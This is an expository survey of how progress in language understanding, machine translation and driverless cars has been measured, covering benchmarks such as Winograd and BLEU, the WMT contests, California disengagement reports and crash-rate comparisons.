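Within four months, a different kind of system raised accuracy to 49%. More than 80% of the answers appear earlier in the passage, so in October 2016 Zewei Chu and colleagues tried reading-comprehension systems that could only choose a word from the passage.

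### What pretraining changed

Until about 2018, a typical language system started with a list of numbers for each word, the same in every sentence, and learned the rest from labelled examples of one task. Pretraining gives a system much more to start with. The network first learns to predict missing words in ordinary text, which needs no labelling because the text supplies the right answers. Knowing where people keep milk, for example, helps it finish "He put the milk back in the ___".

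Three systems in 2018 made this approach standard:

- ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in February, used recurrent networks that read text in both directions. It gave each word numbers that depended on the sentence, so "bank" had different ones next to "river" and next to "loan". Researchers fed these into their existing systems. One SQuAD system rose from 81.1 to 85.8.
- GPT, from OpenAI in June, was a transformer that learned to predict the next word in several thousand books. OpenAI then trained the whole network a little further on each task, which is called fine-tuning, so one design could handle many tasks.
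- BERT, from Google in October, was a transformer that learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of the gap. Google also fine-tuned it for each task.

Parsing also improved. In 2018, Nikita Kitaev and Dan Klein's parser scored 93.6 on the standard newspaper test without pretraining and 95.1 with ELMo, which removed about a quarter of the remaining errors.

GLUE, also from 2018, averages scores on nine English tasks, including the old entailment contests and a version of the Winograd challenge. GPT scored 72.8, BERT 80.5 and people 87.1. Pretraining did not help equally on every task at first. On the entailment contests alone, GPT got only 56% and BERT 70%, while people got 94%.

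The format of a task could also hide what a system could do. GLUE presents Winograd items as entailment questions, such as whether the sentence about the trophy implies that the suitcase is too large. BERT did no better on these than it would have by always giving the most common answer. It scored 74.7% after Kocijan and his colleagues turned the items back into a choice between two nouns and gave it extra training on pronouns.

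On the 273 Winograd sentences, Kocijan and colleagues list these results:

| Date | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules with knowledge from web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Recurrent language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, without task training | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, trained on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without task training | 88.3% |

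RoBERTa is a version of BERT that Facebook trained for longer on more text. WinoGrande is a set of about 44,000 Winograd-style problems written by paid online workers.

The next table shows how fast scores on the main tests changed. SuperGLUE was a harder replacement for GLUE, and SQuAD 2.0 added more than 50,000 questions that have no answer in the text. The dates and scores for both versions of SQuAD come from the AI Index.

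| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Gain in points | Months | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 67.8 (August 2016) | 91.2 (September 2018) | 23 | 25 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.3 (May 2018) | 89.5 (March 2019) | 23 | 10 | 89.5 |
| GLUE | 72.8 (June 2018) | 88.4 (July 2019) | 16 | 13 | 87.1 |
| Winograd | 72.5 (May 2019) | 90.1 (November 2019) | 18 | 6 | 92 |
| SuperGLUE | 71.5 (May 2019) | 90.3 (January 2021) | 19 | 20 | 89.8 |
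| LAMBADA | 7.3 (June 2016) | 49 (October 2016) | 42 | 4 | – |
| LAMBADA | 63 (February 2019) | 86 (May 2020) | 23 | 15 | – |

LAMBADA has no comparable human score because it includes only passages that two people had already solved. Scores on SQuAD 2.0 rose as much as those on SQuAD 1.1 in less than half the time. Pretraining probably accounts for much of the faster gain, but teams could also reuse what they had built for SQuAD 1.1.

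### Why the tests had stalled

A shortage of labelled data is a good explanation for the slow progress on textual entailment, where accuracy was much higher on the set with 570,000 pairs than in the early contests. SQuAD also came with a lot of training data, and scores on it rose quickly. But the added-sentence tests and the clues in the entailment data suggest that much of what systems learned from labels was specific to one dataset. GPT-3 also reached 88.3% on the Winograd sentences without being trained on thousands of labelled pronoun problems, although some of the test questions were in its training text.

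Evidence also suggests that systems lacked world knowledge. Kocijan and colleagues describe a 2019 logic program that solved 84% of Winograd sentences when a person supplied the background facts and translated each sentence into a form the program could use. When software did the translation, the program solved fewer than half. Reasoning was evidently not its main obstacle, but the result does not show whether it failed because it lacked facts or because the sentences were misinterpreted.

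It is less clear that pretraining supplied the missing knowledge. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model without training them on the task. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun, as in "because the trophy is too ___", and checked whether the model rated "large" as more likely than "small". All three models did no better than chance when they had to get both versions of a pair right. The researchers conclude that most of the progress came from training on Winograd-style problems, yet they argue that no such training set could contain all the facts that common sense requires. Perhaps pretraining gave the models relevant knowledge that they could not use for this task until they were trained on it.

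The practice of choosing tests that systems fail explains LAMBADA's near-zero starting scores very well, and Winograd schemas also leave out easy cases on purpose. It does not explain the slow progress in parsing or information extraction, which researchers worked on because they were useful. It also does not explain how long a test will stay hard. SuperGLUE was designed to include tasks that were still hard for machines, and the best system passed the human average in 20 months.

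The stall is also easy to exaggerate, because some of the tests were new. GLUE appeared in 2018 and LAMBADA in 2016. Only parsing, entailment, information extraction and the Winograd challenge had existed long enough to show years of slow progress.

### Beaten but not informative

In 2016 Charles Ortiz, one of the organisers of the Winograd Schema Challenge contest, told IEEE Spectrum that a winning program would have "demonstrated a significant amount of commonsense knowledge". In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues, who include several of the challenge's developers, judged that systems had largely overcome the challenge without demonstrating such knowledge.

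They argue in part that the scores may be inflated. They cite Elazar and colleagues, who found that a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande scored 89.7% on single sentences but only 79.4% when it had to get both versions of a pair right. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because 89.7% accuracy on each sentence would give about 80% on pairs (0.897 × 0.897) if errors were independent. A careful person who made occasional mistakes would also score lower on pairs.

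A stronger result is that the model still chose the right noun 65% of the time, rather than the expected 50%, when most of the sentence was deleted, leaving only a fragment such as "because it is too large". The test sentences or the training data must contain unintended clues. But simple word associations do not explain most of the score. An earlier study had identified 37 sentences that people could solve by association, for example because a roof is more likely than a tree to need repair. Without those sentences, the model's accuracy was still 89.5%.

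The larger objection is to the designers' assumption that machines would have to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, as people seem to do. Kocijan and colleagues now call this a mistake, because a system can learn enough patterns from text to choose the right noun without being able to use the same knowledge elsewhere. When models answered correctly, they often could not pick out the right explanation for their answer. Ortiz suggested in 2013 that systems should have to explain their choices, but the designers left this out because they had no clear way to score explanations.

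The items also covered little of what people know. Only one required reasoning about what one person knows of another's beliefs, and none dealt with ethical choices. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that researchers would find clever techniques for this one kind of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever".

Kocijan and colleagues suggested broader tests, such as giving free-form answers to questions about a long document, though these are harder to score. They considered common sense largely unsolved by the systems of the time.

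## Machine translation, judged by word overlap and by people

A sentence can have many good translations, so researchers cannot mark a translation system against a simple answer key. They use software to compare its output with a human translation, or they ask people to rate it. Both methods show that translation between major European languages improved a lot from 2007 to 2017, but they give different estimates of how much progress sped up when neural networks replaced earlier approaches.

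### Rules, phrases and neural networks

In 1966, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) gave the first well-known verdict on progress in machine translation, after reviewing about a decade of research for the US government. The committee, chaired by John Pierce, who attacked speech recognition three years later, concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. It saw no prospect of useful systems soon. US funding then fell sharply. In one of the committee's experiments, readers rated the intelligibility of human and machine translations of Russian sentences on a nine-point scale, much as judges did in later contests.

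Since then the field has used three main methods, which can be compared using one sentence. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014) gives an example that reads, in shortened form, "The ecotax portico in Pont-de-Buis was taken down on Thursday morning." The portico was a frame over a road, used to charge lorries an environmental tax. A human translator wrote "Le portique écotaxe de Pont-de-Buis a été démonté jeudi matin."

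A rule-based system looks up each word in a dictionary and works out the grammar of the sentence. It then applies rules to reorder or drop words, for example by putting "portique" before "écotaxe" and dropping "on" before the day. Linguists have to write the rules for each pair of languages. If the dictionary has no entry for "take down", the system may translate "taken" and "down" separately.

Phrase-based systems, which dominated from the early 2000s, learn from large collections of human translations. They count which word sequences tend to correspond and store each pair with its probability. "Was taken down" might match "a été démonté" (dismantled) in some documents and "a été retiré" (removed) in others. To translate a sentence, the system splits it into phrases, tries different translations and orders, and keeps the most probable combination. As in speech recognition, a language model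 helps by estimating how natural each version sounds.

In neural translation, a single network reads the whole sentence and then writes the translation one word at a time:

P(translation) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | source, word 1) × …

An early translation network produced "Le ___ de ___ à ___ a été pris le jeudi matin", where the blanks stand for words outside its vocabulary. The grammar is mostly fine, but the sentence says that a structure was "taken" when it was actually taken down. When the vocabulary was 40,000 French words, each test sentence contained 1.33 unknown words on average. Luong and colleagues trained the network to identify the English word corresponding to each blank, so that a dictionary could supply the translation afterwards.

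### How BLEU works

BLEU, which researchers at IBM introduced in 2002, is a translation score based on how many short word sequences match a human translation, called the reference:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to p₄. A sequence counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference, so a system gains nothing by repeating "the". The brevity penalty discourages systems from leaving out difficult parts. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output in words.

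Suppose the reference translation is "The toll gantry was taken down on Thursday morning" and a system writes "The toll gate was taken down on Thursday".

| Length of sequence | Sequences in the output | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| 2 words | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 3 words | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 words | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |

The four shares multiply to 0.125, and the fourth root of that is 0.59. The output is one word shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 9/8), or 0.88. Multiplying 0.59 by 0.88 gives a BLEU score of about 0.52, which researchers usually write as 52.

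Another system might write "Workers dismantled the toll gantry on Thursday morning". That is a better translation, but it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero. In practice researchers add up the matches over thousands of sentences before calculating the shares, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues found that BLEU badly underrated a rule-based system compared with statistical ones.

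### Why the scores do not form one curve

BLEU scores depend on how software splits text into words, for instance whether it separates a comma from the word before it. Luong and colleagues report that the best phrase-based system for English to French in 2014 scored 37.0 with one common method and 35.8 with another. Their own system scored 37.5 and 36.6, so its lead was either 0.5 or 0.8 points. Matt Post later found that common settings could change a score by as much as 1.8 points.

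Scores for different languages are not comparable either. The best phrase-based system for English to German scored 20.7 on the same year's test, but that does not mean its translations were about half as good. German has many compound words and word endings, so a translation has more ways to miss an exact match. The German systems also had far less training data.

Changing the test sentences matters even more. The main source of tests is WMT, a yearly contest that began as a workshop in 2006 and uses new texts each time. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, ran the same system on the 2007 and 2012 tests for seven language pairs. Its average BLEU score was 41.5 on the 2007 tests and 30.0 on the 2012 tests. For Czech to English, it dropped from 52.3 to 25.0.

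WMT's human ratings could not show a long-term trend at the time. From 2007, judges ranked five translations of the same sentence from best to worst. These rankings could show which system was best each year, but not whether it was better than the previous year's winner.

### What Graham and colleagues measured

To compare machine translation in 2007 and 2012, Graham and colleagues paid online workers to rate translations by each year's best systems, one at a time, on a scale from 0 to 100. For fluency, workers saw only the translation and rated how far they agreed that it was fluent. For adequacy, they rated how well it expressed the meaning of a human translation shown next to it. Neither task required them to know the original language.

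The researchers also included damaged copies of some translations, with words moved or deleted. They discarded the ratings of workers who did not reliably score these copies lower, which removed more than 40% of the workers and left about 140,000 ratings. Around 99% of the remaining workers gave consistent average scores when they saw the same translations again.

The 2012 sentences were harder, so Graham and colleagues corrected for difficulty using the system that had translated both tests:

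five-year gain = (best 2012 − best 2007) + (current system on 2007 test − current system on 2012 test)

The differences add up to 10.4 points for fluency, (58.0 − 53.5) + (64.1 − 58.2), and 10.3 points for adequacy, (56.0 − 54.0) + (65.0 − 56.7).

| Language pair | Fluency gain | Adequacy gain | BLEU change, uncorrected | BLEU gain, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 22.1 | 20.6 | −2.7 | 24.6 |
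| German to English | 9.6 | 14.3 | +2.7 | 14.5 |
| French to English | 10.3 | 7.5 | +2.9 | 10.3 |
| Spanish to English | 9.2 | 7.8 | −1.6 | 11.3 |
| English to Spanish | 12.4 | 11.8 | +6.2 | 15.7 |
| English to French | 8.8 | 7.4 | +4.6 | 11.0 |
| English to German | 0.0 | 2.9 | +2.6 | 7.5 |
| Average | 10.4 | 10.3 | +2.1 | 13.5 |

Czech to English, which started from a low level, raises the average. Without it, the gains would be about 8.5 points. Human ratings for English to German barely improved.

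More than half of the fluency gain and four fifths of the adequacy gain come from the correction. The correction could be too large, because the 2007 test had been public for years and a current system might have been trained on some of its sentences. The system's BLEU score of 52.3 on the old Czech test is high enough to make this a real concern. The uncorrected gains of 4.5 and 2.0 points are a cautious lower estimate.

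### From phrase-based to neural systems

The 2014 news test is a better measure of the change to neural networks because researchers kept using it for years. The table combines results from Luong and colleagues, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

| System | English to French | English to German |
|---|---|---|
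| Best phrase-based system, 2014 | 37.0 | 20.7 |
| Early neural network with attention | 28.5 | 16.5 |
| Five neural networks combined, 2014 | 34.8 | – |
| Luong and colleagues, eight networks combined | 37.5 | – |
| Google, one network, 2016 | 39.0 | 24.6 |
| Google, eight networks combined, 2016 | 41.2 | 26.3 |
| Transformer, one network, 2017 | 41.8 | 28.4 |

Google's network split rare words into pieces, such as "fe" and "ud" for "feud", so it could spell out an unfamiliar name instead of leaving a blank. Training one basic English-French network took about six days on 96 GPUs. The transformer then beat a combination of eight of these networks while using far less computing.

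Neural systems improved very quickly, but they started well below phrase-based ones. As a result, the state of the art in English-to-French translation rose by only half a point when neural systems first took the lead.

Graham and colleagues' corrected BLEU gains suggest that scores had earlier risen by roughly 2.2 points a year for English to French and 1.5 for English to German. From the best phrase-based systems of 2014 to Google's combined networks of 2016, scores rose by 2.1 points a year for French and 2.8 for German. By this measure, progress nearly doubled in speed for German but did not speed up for French.

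Human ratings suggest a bigger change. Wu and colleagues asked people who knew both languages to rate 500 English-French translations from the 2014 test on a scale from 0 to 6. The phrase-based system scored 3.87, Google's combined networks 4.46 and the human translation 4.82. The networks' gain of 0.59 over the phrase-based system is about 10% of the scale. In Graham and colleagues' ratings, English-to-French translation improved by about 8 points out of 100 in five years. If the two scales are roughly equivalent, which is a big assumption, the neural system made about six years of progress at that earlier rate in two years. That is a discontinuity of about four years, well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

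In published research, the switch to neural networks therefore looks more like faster improvement than a sudden jump. The change was more abrupt for users of Google Translate. In tests on sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, the rating for English to Spanish rose from 4.89 with the old production system to 5.43 with the new one, compared with 5.50 for human translators. For Chinese to English, it rose from 3.69 to 4.26, compared with 4.64 for human translators.

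Wu and colleagues describe these results as a reduction in translation errors of about 60% or more. But their percentages match how much the new system narrowed the gap to human ratings, which is different from counting errors. For Chinese to English, the shortfall from a perfect score of 6 fell by only 25%.

The same experiments show how BLEU can mislead developers. Google's team trained its networks further to raise their BLEU scores directly. The networks' combined score for English to French rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. The team left this step out of its tests on production data.

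### Microsoft's parity claim

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that it had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Hany Hassan and colleagues had bilingual crowd workers rate translations of single sentences from the 2017 WMT test. The best Microsoft system and a new set of professional translations both scored about 69 out of 100, with no statistically significant difference. WMT's original human translation scored only about 62, so the comparison depended heavily on the quality of the human baseline.

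Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison of human and machine translation with professional translators, who judged both single sentences and whole articles. On adequacy, the translators had no significant preference for single sentences, but for whole articles they preferred the human version about half the time and the machine's less than 40% of the time. They rated the human translations more fluent in both settings. When a system translates the same name in two different ways, each sentence can look correct on its own, so only a reader of the full article will notice.

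Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. Human translations were significantly better than machine translations on the sentences originally written in Chinese. Expert translators saw a wider gap between the two than non-experts did.

The replies make it hard to defend human parity in translating Chinese news as a general claim. Microsoft's result does hold when crowd workers rate isolated sentences. As in speech recognition, the outcome depended on which people were chosen and what context they had.

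### Harder tests in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the organisers of WMT thought their tests had become too easy. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". The organisers kept the news, speech and social media documents that a model predicted, from the original text, would be hardest to translate. For 14 of the 16 language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translated passage and then scored it from 0 to 100.

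Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs. Human translations were in the top group for six of the 15 pairs that had them. The next table also includes Shy-hunyuan-MT, a specialised translation system that came first in the automatic ranking for all but one pair.

| Language pair | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 |
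| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 3.2 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 87.1 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 87.2 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 80.2 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 4.8 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it using automatic scores closely related to those in the ranking, which may explain why it did worse when people judged it. Systems translating into Egyptian Arabic often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, a mistake that automatic scores can easily miss.

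These results are not strong enough evidence that machines had overtaken professional translators in most of these languages. Kocmi and colleagues note that the human translations came from various agencies and did not get the editing a published book would. Some annotators also disagreed a lot. For English to Chinese, the correlation between their scores was only 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In Serbian, some annotators marked every word of a translation as wrong because it used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. In Maasai, even the human translation scored below 10, so the ratings probably did not measure quality properly.

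Because the selected texts are harder, scores also cannot be compared with those from earlier years unless someone uses one fixed system to link the years, as Graham and colleagues did.

For 2026, WMT (2026) planned contrastive ratings, in which annotators compare competing translations, and dropped human translations for many language pairs. Where it kept them, it encouraged translators to start by correcting machine output, which saves work but means the translations no longer independently measure what people can do.

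AI models now do much of the judging too. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team scored recent models on 20 language pairs from the 2026 test. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first with 92.6 out of 100, but it was also one of the two judges. With an OpenAI model as the judge, it scored 83.46, just behind Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 83.51. The choice of judge affected which of the two ranked higher, but both stayed near the top.

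*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) raises the possibility of another bias. An AI judge given no human reference may score translations more leniently when they stay close to the structure of the original, as corrected machine output does, and so penalise the freer choices of someone who translates from scratch.

Word overlap still agrees with human judgments better than might be expected. *Hy-MT3* includes results from the 2026 contest for evaluation methods, where a variant of BLEU scored 0.885 for agreement with people on which system was better. The best AI judge scored 0.924, while xCOMET, a neural network trained to imitate human ratings, scored only 0.822. But on individual passages, the BLEU variant's correlation with human ratings was only 0.57, compared with 0.74 for the best AI judge.

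Human ratings of single passages are noisy as well. Ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English for Tencent, and their scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of almost 16 points out of 100. Reliably detecting a gain of 10 points, like the one between 2007 and 2012, therefore requires averaging many ratings.

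## Driverless cars, from desert races to road reports

Driving has no shared test set to provide a continuous record. The early evidence comes from three races that DARPA held between 2004 and 2007, and the later evidence comes from companies' reports of driving on public roads. In the first race, the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week.

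### The three DARPA races

Nobody rode in the vehicles or controlled them remotely. In the two desert races, called Grand Challenges, teams received the route as a list of GPS points about two hours before the start.

| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | none | 7.4 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, one over the ten-hour limit | 6 h 54 min |
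| November 2007 | about 60 miles of streets | 11 | 6 | 4 h 10 min |

DARPA offered a $1 million prize in its 2004 desert race for driverless vehicles, but nobody won it. Sandstorm, a converted military truck, went furthest. Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come* describes how the truck was off by six inches on a sharp bend and got stuck.

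Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won $2 million in 2005 with an average speed of 19.1 miles an hour. According to Vision Systems Design, it finished 11 minutes and 42 seconds ahead of the next vehicle, Sandstorm. All but one of the 23 finalists drove farther than any vehicle had in 2004.

The third race, the Urban Challenge, took place on the streets of a closed air base. The cars had to obey traffic rules and deal with each other and with human drivers, but not with pedestrians or traffic lights. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, beating Stanford's Junior by about 20 minutes.

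Distance to the first failure is a crude measure of progress, so the rise from 7.4 miles to 132 in 19 months does not necessarily mean the cars became 18 times better. AFCEA, a defence technology association, reports that the 2004 road became narrow and steep at the fifth mile. A car that failed there would have scored badly even if it could have handled most of the later course. The 2005 finishers might have kept going well past 132 miles.

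### What changed between 2004 and 2005

Detailed maps were already in use in 2004. Before that year's race, Carnegie Mellon's team mapped about 50,000 square miles around the route, and people and software planned a safe path through the area. But a map can't show a newly fallen rock or whether a car has drifted off its path. The team planned its route in advance again in 2005, and its cars came second and third, so the approach could work once the cars sensed and steered well enough.

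Stanford relied more on the car's own sensors. Five laser scanners on Stanley's roof measured the ground ahead, and software built a height map from the measurements as the car moved. A sudden step in height suggested a rock or a ditch. But the car bounced, and if the software's estimate of its tilt was wrong by half a degree, ground 20 metres away appeared about 17 centimetres too high or too low (20 m × tan 0.5°), so a flat track could seem to have an obstacle on it.

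The team used machine learning to decide which steps to believe:

1. A person drove Stanley through the desert.
2. The software labelled the ground under the wheels as safe and strips on either side as probable obstacles.
3. It adjusted its thresholds, including its allowance for tilt errors, to fit those labels.

Stanley's lasers could reliably detect obstacles only about 20 metres ahead, which was too short a range for high speeds, so a camera extended the view. The software recorded the colour of ground that the lasers had just found safe, looked for similar colours further ahead, and kept updating as the desert changed. If it couldn't find a clear road, Stanley slowed down. In *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge*, Thrun, who led the team, describes machine learning as central to interpreting the sensor data. Stanley didn't have to tell a cyclist from a signpost, a task that later gains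 in object detection made much easier.

### California's disengagement reports

Google began a driverless car project in 2009 with engineers from both leading teams, and the project later became Waymo. From 2014, every company with a California permit to test such cars on public roads had to report its disengagements each year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode after a detected failure, or because safety requires the test driver to take control immediately.

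Companies reported the date, place and cause of each event, along with every car's monthly mileage. The reports left out driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as any service under a deployment permit, which a company needs to operate commercially (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026).

The usual measure is autonomous test miles divided by disengagements. For Waymo in 2025, that is 3,346,709 / 174, or 19,234 miles per disengagement, according to Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. The earlier figures below come from The Robot Report for 2016 and 2017, Automotive Fleet for 2018, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) for 2019 and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) for 2020. Each reporting year ends in November.

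| Year | Waymo's test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | – | 5,128 |
| 2017 | about 353,000 | 63 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | 1.26 million | – | over 11,000 |
| 2019 | – | – | about 13,200 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |

Between 2016 and 2020 the figure grew by about 55% a year. In 2025 it was about a third lower than in 2020, whereas growth at the earlier rate would have taken it to about 270,000 miles. Chance explains some of this, since the 2020 figure is based on only 21 events and its 95% range runs from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles. But by 2025 Waymo was carrying the public without drivers in several cities, so its cars had probably not got worse.

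### Why the measure misleads

Each company had to judge when safety required the driver to step in. Suppose a company's drivers take over 100 times in 500,000 miles. Reporting every takeover gives 5,000 miles per disengagement, while leaving out 80 that the company judges merely cautious gives 25,000 for the same driving.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the disengagement reporting rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is broader than the rule's own text. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) also used "disengagement" more broadly than the state did. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams report different things.

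The choice of roads matters as much. A car might disengage once every 2,000 miles downtown and once every 50,000 miles in quiet suburbs. It would average about 3,800 miles per disengagement if it drove half its miles in each area, and about 14,700 if it drove 90% of them in the suburbs.

Because newspapers ranked companies by these numbers, companies had an incentive to report fewer events. They could also tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would improve the score but make testing more dangerous. The drivers' decisions had a large effect on the totals. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites a sample of Waymo's disengagements from 2014 to 2016 in which drivers initiated about half.

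The figures were also weak indicators of later safety. In 2019 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reported one disengagement per 12,221 miles, close to Waymo's figure. But in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) found that Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco had a crash rate below their human benchmark, while Cruise's rate was well above it.

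By the 2020s, the disengagement reports left out most of the driving. In 2024, Waymo drove about 18.5 million miles without a driver in San Francisco and Los Angeles. The reports for almost the same period covered 4.5 million miles from all companies combined, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

California dropped disengagement reporting in new rules that took effect on 28 April 2026. The DMV concluded that the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and mileage, including mileage in commercial service. Identifying a system failure still requires some judgement, but hard braking has a physical definition. The DMV's February proposal defined it, on faster roads, as a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least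 half a second and reduces the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second.

### Forecasts of the 2010s

In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would run a large ride service in 2021, using cars without steering wheels. Cruise planned to have a large robotaxi service by the end of 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

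Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars drove only about 74,000 miles there without a driver that year. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. These figures and dates come from *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. In July 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still described Tesla as testing driverless vehicles.

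Brin's forecast was about three years too early for a first service in one city, but the predictions of large fleets by 2020 or 2021 were much less accurate. Still, growth was fast once one service worked. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix reached 20.9 million in 2024, about 280 times the 2020 figure.

### Crash rates against human drivers

Crashes per million miles measure safety more directly than disengagements, but a fair comparison between automated vehicles and human drivers needs the same definition of a crash for both. Since 2021 a US federal order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 they had to report even the slightest contact. Human drivers often don't report even substantial crashes to the police.

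Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 372 incidents involving Waymo cars without a driver, from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes for 25 and maybe for 39, and counted all 64. Counting all 372 incidents, over about 50 million miles, would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles and make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers, who had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

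| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Austin's rate is based on two crashes. The overall reduction has a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Counting only the 25 definite cases would raise the reduction to 88%.

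Matching the roads is harder. Teoh and colleagues left out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' crashes occurred, because Waymo did not run driverless cars on them during the study. They could not adjust for every other difference. Waymo's miles were also spread differently across the cities, but this hardly affects the result. At the human crash rates in the table, people driving Waymo's mileage in each city would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

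Differences within cities are a bigger worry. About 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. The researchers had no data on mileage by speed limit, so they could not tell how much of Waymo's advantage came from the choice of streets.

Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, but 31 of its 64 cars had nobody inside who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more serious crashes of driverless cars from all companies. People were injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% for human drivers. When the driverless car was occupied, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%.

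Companies write the incident descriptions, which is another possible source of bias. Jang used an AI model to classify which vehicle hit the other based on these descriptions. The recorded damage indicated that the driverless car hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only 7 of them. Using the damage records instead, Jang still found that driverless cars were far less likely than human-driven vehicles to be the striking vehicle in rear-end crashes.

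Insurance claims don't rely on those descriptions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles through June 2026 shows 82% fewer injury crashes. Since several methods show a reduction, Waymo's cars very likely crash less than human drivers do on the streets where they operate, though this finding does not extend to other companies.

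### Rare events and a task that keeps changing

Even 50 million miles are too few to compare rates of fatal crashes. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so they would average about 1.1 over Waymo's mileage. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result (e^−1.1 = 0.33). Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

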